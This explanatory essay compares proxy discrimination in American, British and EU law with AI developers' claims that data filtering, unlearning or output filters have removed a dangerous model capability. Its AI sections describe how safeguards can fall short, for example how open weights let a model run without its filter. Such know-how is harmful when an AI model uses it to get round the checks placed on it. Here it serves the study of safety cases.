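# Proxy discrimination and claims that a dangerous AI capability has been removed

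## What do a deleted attribute and a removed capability have in common?

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision-maker ignores a trait that the law forbids it to use, such as race, but still reaches much the same decisions by using other information that correlates with the trait. The practice is older than computing. American mortgage lenders who engaged in redlining, which meant refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, did not need to ask any applicant's race. Developers of AI systems have since run into a similar problem. A developer may say that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it kept certain material out of the model's training or removed it afterwards, while the model still has a lot of related knowledge that its users want.

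A lender's programmers want to predict which borrowers will default, and they leave race out of the model's inputs. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that American programmers generally do this because the country's equality law leans towards formal colour-blindness. The lender's programmers keep zip code and income, which help to predict default but also track race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written from inside the lending firm Upstart, adds that surnames and occupations are neutral-looking inputs that can carry the same information. Lenders know that such inputs can reveal race because they use them to check their own models for bias. They rarely have their customers' race on file, so they usually estimate it from surname and address, by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

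In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a language model that is very good at writing software. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks. The model still got much better at them, which Anthropic attributes to an increase in its general capability. It comes close to the company's stronger Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but is well behind at turning them into working attacks.

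A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race, sex or religion, that the law forbids people to use as a basis for certain decisions, for example when a landlord chooses a tenant. A *proxy* is a variable, or a combination of variables, that can stand in for one that is absent or forbidden. The first name on a CV usually reveals the applicant's sex, and a browsing history can reveal it even if no single page in it would. Both examples come from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). *Fairness through unawareness* is the rule that a model is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. An employer follows this rule by removing the box for sex from the application form, even if the form still asks for a name.

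In AI, a *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if misused, such as coaching an untrained person through making a nerve agent. A *removal claim* is a developer's statement that a model lacks such a capability because of something the developer did to its training data or its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that make up the model. "We took the virology papers out, so it can't help anyone build a virus" is a removal claim. In its remark about Opus 5, Anthropic says what it held back but reports that the model gained much of the skill anyway, so the remark contains only the first half of a removal claim.

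A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the operator of a fairground ride might show an inspector load tests and maintenance logs to argue that the ride is safe for anyone over a certain height. A removal claim is part of a safety case's *inability argument*, the argument that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it.

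### How a model comes to have a capability, and where a developer can step in

A language model begins as a network with random weights. In *pretraining*, the developer runs a very large amount of text through it, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next word a little better. The model picks up facts and skills through these adjustments, without anyone writing them in. If understanding what a program does helps to predict its next line, training will tend to produce that understanding. In *post-training*, which follows, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and set it tasks that a computer can check, such as repairing a broken program until it passes its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes pretraining on public web pages, other datasets and text from other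 models, followed by post-training to make the model behave as an assistant.

A capability that arises this way may not have a single source. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, an early post on the subject, raised the possibility that a model could learn to conduct cyberattacks from computer science textbooks. The capability also has no particular location in the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not a database in which an engineer can find and delete an entry. A developer who wants to remove a capability, or at least put it out of reach, can intervene at four points: the data, the later training, the weights, or a filter around the finished model.

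*Data filtering* removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of a pretraining corpus and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when someone put it in the prompt. Anthropic has run a similar experiment, using a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to identify the harmful documents. It chose to filter the data because it is hard, with existing methods, to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model without hurting its other abilities.

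In the later training, a developer can withhold practice, as Anthropic did with cyber tasks, or train the model to refuse. Training it to refuse, usually called safety training, leaves the capability in place and changes when the model uses it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that this approach is vulnerable to users who lie, because the model has to judge whether a request is legitimate from what the user has typed.

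*Unlearning* changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen material. Researchers have used the word for two aims, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates them. A developer may want to undo the influence of particular examples, or to remove the concept that those examples represent. The lender has a similar choice between deleting the race column and deleting the information it conveyed. Anthropic has tried to make removal easier by preparing for it in advance. Its method, GRAM, adds a group of neurons to every layer of the network for each subject that has both good and harmful uses. When the model trains on a virology text, only the virology group is updated, and the general weights stay frozen. The developer can later delete the group.

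A filter does not change the model. On Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, show that such a filter does not remove a capability. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

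*Position* (2026), a paper on capability control, divides the list differently, using three headings (data, learning and system) and putting unlearning and safety training together under learning. That grouping hides a difference that matters when judging removal claims. Successful unlearning would support the claim that a model cannot do something, while safety training supports only the claim that it usually won't.

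### Target and proxy

In both fields, someone removes a target (T) but keeps related material, the proxy (P), because it is useful. The question is whether P restores the effect T had.

For the lender, T is the race column and P is the zip code, the surname and anything else that tracks race. For the developer, T might be practice at cyberattacks or papers on dangerous viruses, and P is programming skill or ordinary biology. Deleting P as well is always possible, but it makes the model less useful. According to Sharma, lenders typically drop the inputs they identify as proxies, and their models then predict less well. The length of an applicant's credit history, for instance, is useful to an underwriter but also reveals a good deal about the applicant's age, which American lenders may not base a decision on. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry. The formulas of toxic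 molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, but removing all of it from a model to prevent this would throw away far too much.

The same group describes a case in which P visibly restored T. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's unlicensed drawings of Mickey Mouse. But the training data included people's own photographs, some of which showed Mickey, and the model can produce an image that a court might well find too similar to the character. Removing those photographs too would still leave pictures of people in costume and of other cartoon mice, and it is hard to say which of these belong to T.

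*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that no single training document contained. Researchers gave Paris the label "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between City 50337 and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added to the distances. They did the same for four other cities, using about 5,000 training examples for each city. The models then answered questions about what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. Their accuracy was well above chance, even though the prompts included no distances and the models wrote out no reasoning.

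This is good evidence that models can combine scattered hints, but weaker evidence that they can rebuild missing knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, and the researchers hid only the link between the city and a label. A developer who filters out a dangerous fact hopes that the model never learns the fact at all. The results were also unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex structures. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, and both models are now old. That trend should worry anyone whose safety case assumes that models can't combine scattered hints.

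Removing information is harder for the developer than for the lender. The lender can delete the race column from a table of loan applications, but a corpus of text has no columns to delete. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) concludes that fairness through unawareness is impossible by design for language models, because references to sex or national origin run throughout ordinary writing and cutting them out distorts the rest. Dangerous knowledge is rarer than references to sex, so filtering it is more feasible, but someone still has to decide which documents contain it.

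### What taking the target away might mean

Removing T may achieve nothing if P stays. This is the usual criticism of fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* repeats it, describing the deletion as ineffective because the remaining features redundantly encode the deleted attribute, meaning they contain the same information in another form. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises a similar concern about models, which may combine harmless-looking pieces of information for harmful purposes.

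Deleting an attribute may instead have a partial, measurable effect. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without the protected attribute and found across several datasets that leaving it out can narrow the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. The usual verdict against deletion is therefore too sweeping, at least for lending-style models. Opus 5 lags behind Mythos 5 in writing exploits, but this is less clear evidence of a partial effect. Mythos 5 is also stronger in other ways, so the gap between the two models does not isolate the effect of withholding cyber practice.

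On a stricter view, removing T counts only if it changes outcomes, so that more applicants from the disadvantaged group get loans or a person with bad intentions gets less far with the model. A removal can pass the measurable test without changing outcomes. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the knowledge, but a user who already had the right documents could supply it to them.

The central question is whether removal means nothing, something measurable, or something only when outcomes change. People have worked on this question for far longer in discrimination law than in AI safety. AI safety researchers can borrow arguments and tests from that work, but no legal doctrine governs capability removal or sets out what a developer must show before calling a capability gone. The comparison is an analogy, and it may fail where the two cases differ. For example, a biased lending model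 does its harm across thousands of decisions, while a single success with a weapon might be enough to cause serious harm. The law is also less settled than an outsider might expect. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* documents disagreement among both courts and programmers about what makes a variable a proxy for race.

No published work seems to compare deleted attributes with removed capabilities explicitly, though several come close. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats bias and hazardous knowledge as two applications of the same removal methods. It recommends tests that cover "indirect attributes" and "semantic neighbors", both of which are proxies. Bogen and colleagues come closest. Their chemistry and Mickey Mouse examples each involve a target and its proxies, though they don't use those terms. Bogen's co-authors include Solon Barocas, who had earlier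 written with Andrew Selbst on how data-driven decisions produce discrimination. The paper's own parallel with fairness concerns the relation between a model's risk scores and a magistrate's use of them in bail decisions. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any technique will produce a model that does "everything but X", and they expect that judges and policymakers will have to decide what counts as a reasonable effort at removal.

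## When does the law treat a neutral criterion as a forbidden one?

An American who loses out under a neutral rule can challenge it by proving that somebody chose it to disadvantage a protected group (*disparate treatment*), or by showing that it burdens the group more than other people without sufficient justification (*disparate impact*). The British and EU counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination covers some neutral rules that an American court would not count as disparate treatment. Since 2025 the US federal government has been giving up on disparate impact. A lender that deletes race from its model but keeps the zip code now has less reason to worry that using the zip code burdens one racial group more than others, and more reason to worry about being accused of keeping it for that purpose.

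### Redlining

Much of this law developed around neighbourhoods. In 1933 Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to refinance the mortgages of people about to lose their homes. Between 1935 and 1940 its staff, with the help of local estate agents, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities for lending risk, from A (green) to D (red). Their survey forms covered the houses' condition and the residents' incomes, but also the share of residents who were Black or foreign-born.

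The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured private lenders against default, so its opinion of a neighbourhood strongly influenced whether a buyer there could get a long mortgage with a small deposit. In its *Underwriting Manual*, the agency told valuers to watch for "inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants (clauses in a property's deeds) that kept out people of other races.

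The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, or to discriminate in home lending, because of race, colour, religion or national origin. Congress did not mention neighbourhoods, but in *Laufman v. Oakley Building & Loan* (1976) a federal court in Ohio held that the Act covered redlining. The Laufmans, who were white, said the lender had turned them down because the house they wanted was in a racially mixed part of Cincinnati.

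Economic historians disagree about how much the neighbourhood grades reflected race and how much they reflected risk. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) compared places on either side of boundaries between grades. Because surveyors often drew these boundaries where neighbourhoods already differed, the economists also looked at similar places where nobody had drawn a line, and at boundaries that seemed to follow no earlier difference. They found that the lower-graded side became more segregated and had fewer homeowners and lower house values for decades afterwards.

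Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues put more weight on risk in *The HOLC Maps* (2023). They estimated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded areas. Earlier discrimination and poverty had already pushed most of those households into the most distressed parts of the city. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), Fishback, Rose and colleagues found that HOLC had lent widely in Black neighbourhoods, but that the Federal Housing Administration, from its first years, insured almost nothing in the poor urban districts where most Black city-dwellers lived. The maps did little to change this pattern.

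The same argument continues over modern lending. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Munnell, Tootell and colleagues studied applications from 1990, when lenders in the area rejected 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of white ones. A gap of about eight percentage points remained after they accounted for credit history, debts and other facts that a lender sees. Critics answered that data errors and missing variables could explain the remaining gap. Tootell used the same data in *Redlining in Boston* (1996) and found that the neighbourhood's racial make-up made no difference to rejections once he accounted for the applicant's own race and finances. The disparity in Boston therefore seemed to depend more on the applicant's race than on the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

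Neighbourhood gaps most plausibly reflect both race and risk. A district where lenders and officials restricted credit for decades may well be a riskier place to lend. A court therefore can't decide a case about zip codes just by asking whether they predict default, because they may predict default and track race for the same historical reason.

### Proving intent

Courts find these cases easiest when the neutral rule has no use except to discriminate on the forbidden ground. In 1910 Oklahoma adopted a literacy test for voters and exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. The rule did not mention race, but the date fell four years before the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote by race, and very few Black Oklahomans had an ancestor who could vote then. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915) the Supreme Court struck down the exemption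 because it could find no reason for the date except to restore the conditions that the amendment had abolished.

Oklahoma then tried a different proxy. Under a 1916 law, people who had voted in 1914 under the old rules stayed on the register, while most others had twelve days to sign up or permanently lose the right to vote. The Court struck down that law too, in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), 23 years after the registration window closed. The episode shows that if courts strike down proxies one at a time, a determined legislature can write another.

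Most neutral rules do have another use, and for those the Court requires much more proof of intent. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for civil service jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee, got the second-highest mark on the exam for one post. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and gave the job to a veteran with a lower mark than hers. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) the Court upheld the preference. Legislators must have known how it would affect women, but the Constitution forbids a rule chosen at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not one chosen merely "in spite of" that effect. The Court also noted that the preference disadvantaged many men who had never served.

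Feeney's case concerned the constitutional limits on government, but the same idea applies to disparate treatment claims against private firms. A lender does not commit disparate treatment if it uses zip codes because they predict default, even if it knows that some Black applicants will be denied loans as a result.

*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) concerned years of service, which naturally tend to rise with age, a protected trait. The Hazen Paper Company fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service that entitled him to a pension. The Supreme Court held that years of service are "analytically distinct" from age, since a 60-year-old may be newly hired and a 35-year-old may have served more than ten years. Firing Biggins to avoid paying the pension would break pensions law, but would not by itself be age discrimination. The Court left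 open a claim against an employer that assumes workers with pensions are older and targets them to get rid of older workers, because that employer is using pension status as a proxy for age. The same criterion can therefore be lawful or unlawful under the age discrimination statute, depending on why the employer used it.

These cases leave a gap for machine-made decisions. A training algorithm that gives weight to zip codes has no purpose of the kind the judges looked for, and its programmers may not know how zip codes affect the model's output. Unless somebody chose the input for its racial effect, a claimant has little chance of proving discriminatory purpose.

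### Judging a rule by its effects

Disparate impact fills part of that gap because the claimant doesn't have to prove intent. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company had openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the lowest-paid department. Most of the other departments already required a high-school diploma. In July 1965, on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect, the company also began to require passing scores on two aptitude tests for jobs in those departments. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees who had joined before these requirements continued to do the jobs satisfactorily. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate, because nobody had shown that the diploma or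 the tests measured ability to do the work.

Out of *Griggs* and later cases came a test with three steps, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The defendant can then justify the practice, in employment by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity and that the defendant has refused to adopt.

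Lending had its own version in Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes. As the bureau recounts in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the old regulation could prohibit a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. The regulation's official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a minimum might exclude more women than men, but the lender could probably keep it if income was related to whether people repaid.

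The last step matters most for proxies because a useful proxy will usually pass the justification step. Lenders can nearly always show that their inputs predict default. But Höltgen and Oliver found that a model with a narrower gap between groups can be almost as accurate. A claimant who can produce such a model can offer it to the court as an alternative, and a lender that has never looked for one is in a weak position.

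The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), by five votes to four. The department gave tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas charity complained that it kept the city segregated by approving too many projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The majority relied on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which describes a consequence regardless of motive. It also warned lower courts that a statistical gap is not enough, because a claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused it. The charity lost when the case went back to Dallas because it failed to show this.

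### Exact proxies in Britain and the EU

In Britain and the EU, a defendant can justify indirect discrimination but generally can't justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. Whether a defendant can justify using a proxy therefore often depends on whether the proxy counts as the protected trait itself. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people into its swimming pool free once they had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75 pence. The council meant only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held, by three to two, that it had discriminated directly. Parliament had set the pension age by sex, so a rule based on pension age was a rule based on sex, and Mr James would have swum free but for being a man.

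An American court that followed *Hazen Paper* would ask what the council was trying to do. The Law Lords asked whether the criterion could be separated from the trait, and in this case it could not.

British judges have kept this route narrow. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), bakers refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The Supreme Court found no direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, because people of any orientation may support gay marriage and the bakers objected to the message regardless of who ordered it. A criterion that merely correlates with a protected trait, however strongly, falls under indirect discrimination.

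The EU's Court of Justice considered a practice close to redlining in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, an electricity company had fixed its meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said that people in the district had been tampering with the meters. The court held that Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there, could complain even though she was not Roma, as the Laufmans could in Ohio. It also held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court, but told it to consider whether the company was relying on stereotypes. The company had apparently suggested that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering, and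 it had applied the measure to everybody in the district for years, whether or not they had tampered with a meter.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) apply these cases to software and argue that some algorithms discriminate directly. Lawyers had mostly assumed that a biased algorithm discriminates indirectly, which its owner can try to justify by the algorithm's accuracy. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges, a criterion that in practice only women would meet. On the paper's argument, the tool was in the same position as the Eastleigh swimming pool, and its owner could not excuse it by good intentions or good predictions. A model might also combine many weak signals that together pick out a protected group exactly, although no single input does.

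The argument works best for exact proxies, which are rare. A zip code never sorts people perfectly by race, and British courts have given no figure for how closely a proxy must match a protected trait before they treat it as that trait. But the argument does offer a way to hold a firm responsible for a proxy that nobody in it chose, which the American intent cases do not.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

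In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since carried out the order in several areas of law and have also paid more attention to a particular kind of proxy.

In July 2025 the Justice Department sent organisations that receive federal money a memorandum on unlawful discrimination. It treated a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy when someone designs or applies it intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. Its examples, which came from diversity programmes, included asking job applicants for "lived experience" or "cultural competence", and recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up. The department used the idea of a proxy mainly against attempts to help minorities. The memorandum is guidance, and courts have been less strict. In 2023 a federal appeals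 court upheld new admission rules at a selective Virginia high school that did not mention race, though some parents argued that officials had adopted them to change the school's racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Its main reason was *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court took the view that Title VI itself reaches only intentional discrimination. The department added that a test based on effects pushes organisations to make decisions by race to avoid liability. It issued the rule without first asking for public comment. Civil rights groups objected to the lack of consultation and to the change itself, because organisations seldom leave evidence of intent and the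 old regulations had let officials act without it.

The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulation and leave the matter to the courts. HUD can change how it investigates complaints and which cases it brings, but it can't undo *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets the Fair Housing Act itself. Claimants would lose the regulation's detailed account of who has to prove what. According to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer markets, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

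### The new lending rule

The CFPB's change bears most directly on the lender with the zip codes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending by sex or marital status, and Congress added race and other traits in 1976. In 1977 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the regulations, concluded that Congress had intended an effects test. It relied on committee reports, one of which named *Griggs* as a guide. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed dropping that reading. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged in April 2026.

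Since 21 July 2026 Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply. Under the bureau's official interpretation, a neutral criterion breaches the Act only if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that trait. This wording closely follows the Justice Department's memorandum. A zip code in a credit model will often function as a proxy without anyone intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait.

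The CFPB's commentary on credit scoring used to warn that neutral factors in a scoring system might fail the effects test. The bureau deleted that warning but kept a sentence saying that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. It also kept the ban on using any protected trait except age as a variable. For credit outside housing, the federal rule now comes close to fairness through unawareness, except that it still forbids deliberately choosing a proxy for a protected trait.

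The bureau's main argument is based on the lending Act's wording. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims, it has looked for language about consequences, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act or "otherwise adversely affect" in the employment statutes. The lending Act forbids a creditor to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other traits, and contains no such phrase. The bureau cited *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), which concerned two neighbouring clauses of the law on age discrimination in employment. The justices agreed that the clause that simply bans discrimination did not support an effects claim, while a plurality found that the clause with "otherwise adversely affect" did.

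Critics answered that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also lacks effects language, and that *Inclusive Communities* applied disparate impact to it anyway. This is their best point, because that section is close to the lending Act in wording and subject. The CFPB replied that the Court had given only a brief explanation, and had relied partly on an exemption for property appraisers that would have been pointless unless Congress expected effects claims. The bureau found no comparable exemption in the lending Act. Critics also noted that the lending Act makes the extent to which a violation was "intentional" a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau thought the word might only separate degrees of intent, a strained but possible reading.

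Precedent doesn't settle whether the lending Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, both with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those judgments. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. By contrast, when Congress amended the Fair Housing Act in 1988, all nine appeals courts that had considered the question under that Act had accepted such claims.

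The agency and its critics also disagree about what an effects test makes lenders do. The CFPB fears that lenders will consider race when designing their policies, to keep outcomes similar across racial groups, and so commit the discrimination that the Act forbids. The worry has some basis in case law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the Black candidates had done badly. Opponents of the rule replied that the bureau had given no example of a lender doing anything like this, and that one applicant's loan doesn't normally come at another's expense, as a promotion does. The bureau also tends to conflate using race to check a model with using race to decide who gets a loan.

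Consumer groups argued that the effects test is most necessary for automated models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The bureau answered that disparate-impact liability would burden AI developers and could hold back models that extend credit to more people. It added that neutral policies can still be unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for intentional discrimination. That is true, but it doesn't answer the consumer groups' objection, which concerns models whose discriminatory effects nobody intended.

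Lenders had also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to test their own models. The bureau declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone could support a claim of intentional discrimination. A cautious lender might stop testing, and then nobody would know whether zip codes were acting as a proxy for race in its models.

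The rule weakens the law against redlining in another way. Regulation B has long forbidden lenders to discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. Its commentary extended the ban to acts and practices, but the bureau has now limited it to words and images. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, notes that the older version had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and marketing out of Black communities. The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes run for profit, which had been a lawful way to direct loans to people whom ordinary lending standards shut out.

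On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop all three of the rule's changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts the case as the second against the rule. Rouzer cites two pieces of evidence that discrimination persists: higher mortgage denial rates for applicants of colour, even at the same credit score and income, and a 30-percentage-point gap between Black and white homeownership, wider than in 1960. The denial rates are more relevant, because the ownership gap has many causes besides lending. The judges will not have to defer to the bureau's interpretation, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means.

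Whatever they decide, the effects test will survive in much of American law. It still applies to mortgages through the Fair Housing Act, so the new rule matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and small-business loans. Many states also have their own versions. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Lenders have begun to challenge state rules too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule and argues that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If judges accept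 that argument as a matter of constitutional law, both state rules and federal statutes would be at risk.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case about an algorithm comes from hiring, where the effects test is written into the statute, so no agency can repeal it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

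Mobley's complaint depends on proxies. He went to Morehouse, a historically Black college, so his CV strongly suggests his race without stating it. Some applications also involved personality tests, which he says can expose depression or anxiety. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that a software company may be liable as the agent of employers who delegate screening to it. In 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. If intent had been the only test, as it now is under Regulation B, the discrimination claims would have ended in 2024.

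Workday has continued to contest the case, but in June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against it, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The company has also argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply, although it is based in California. The judge called this "odd" and said it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings settle only whether Mobley may bring his claims. To win on disparate impact, he has to identify the part of the software that causes a disparity and prove that it does. Workday can then try to show that what the software selects for is related to the job.

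## What makes one thing a proxy for another?

American courts have accepted ancestry and place of residence as proxies for race, but have rejected pending criminal charges and certain hairstyles that correlate strongly with race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds no formal property that separates the accepted proxies from the rejected ones, and concludes that judges make a political choice each time. Programmers make a similar choice when they decide which inputs to drop from a model.

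The law professor Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing definitions into three families. Statistical accounts are based on how the proxy, the forbidden trait and the predicted outcome correlate. Explanatory accounts depend on whether past discrimination is the reason for the connection. Intentional accounts depend on what the decision-maker was trying to do.

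Hellman tests the three accounts on two imaginary cases. In the first, a life insurer is barred from using genetic information, but its algorithm has data on which applicants belong to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease, and it takes membership into account. In the second, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses zip codes to predict repayment, and so excludes a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman calls this unintentional redlining. Both cases seem to involve a proxy, but none of the three accounts covers both.

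### Statistics, history and intent

Hellman's main example of a statistical account is *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020), which sets two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral practice must fall more heavily on a protected group, and its usefulness to the decision-maker must come, "at least in part", from that fact. To check the second condition, a statistician can add the forbidden trait to the model. If the suspected proxy then stops predicting the outcome, it predicted the outcome only because it correlated with the trait.

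The Facebook group meets this test. Membership predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to carry the gene, so an insurer that knew everyone's genes would learn little more from the membership list. In Prince and Schwarcz's own version, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Charging members more would also burden Black applicants. But membership would probably predict claims just as well after the insurer accounted for race, so it would be a proxy for genes, not race.

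The test can be hard to apply. Car and home insurers use credit records, which predict claims, and critics suspect that the records stand in for income or race. Poorer customers might, for example, be more willing to claim for small losses. Prince and Schwarcz think the evidence better supports the explanation that credit records measure how careful people are. An insurer can use credit records profitably without knowing which explanation is right.

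Zip codes in the bank's case do worse on the test, because they also track wealth and income and so would still predict repayment after the bank accounted for race. Hellman concludes that the account misses unintentional redlining. But she takes it to require that a proxy's predictive power come only from the trait, which is stricter than "at least in part". On the looser wording, a zip code could be a partial proxy for race if adding race to the model made the zip code less useful. That would depend on what else the bank knew about its applicants, since a bank with good data on income has less use for race or a proxy for it.

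In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, argues instead that a feature is a proxy for a protected group when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against that group. The feature need not correlate with the group today. Her subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses the word first to mean deliberate and then, as philosophers use it, to mean being about something else.

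Johnson's account fits the bank's case well, because discrimination helps explain who lives in which zip code. But it fits the insurer's case badly, because people with an inherited disease and their families would probably want to meet others in the same position even in a society that had never mistreated them.

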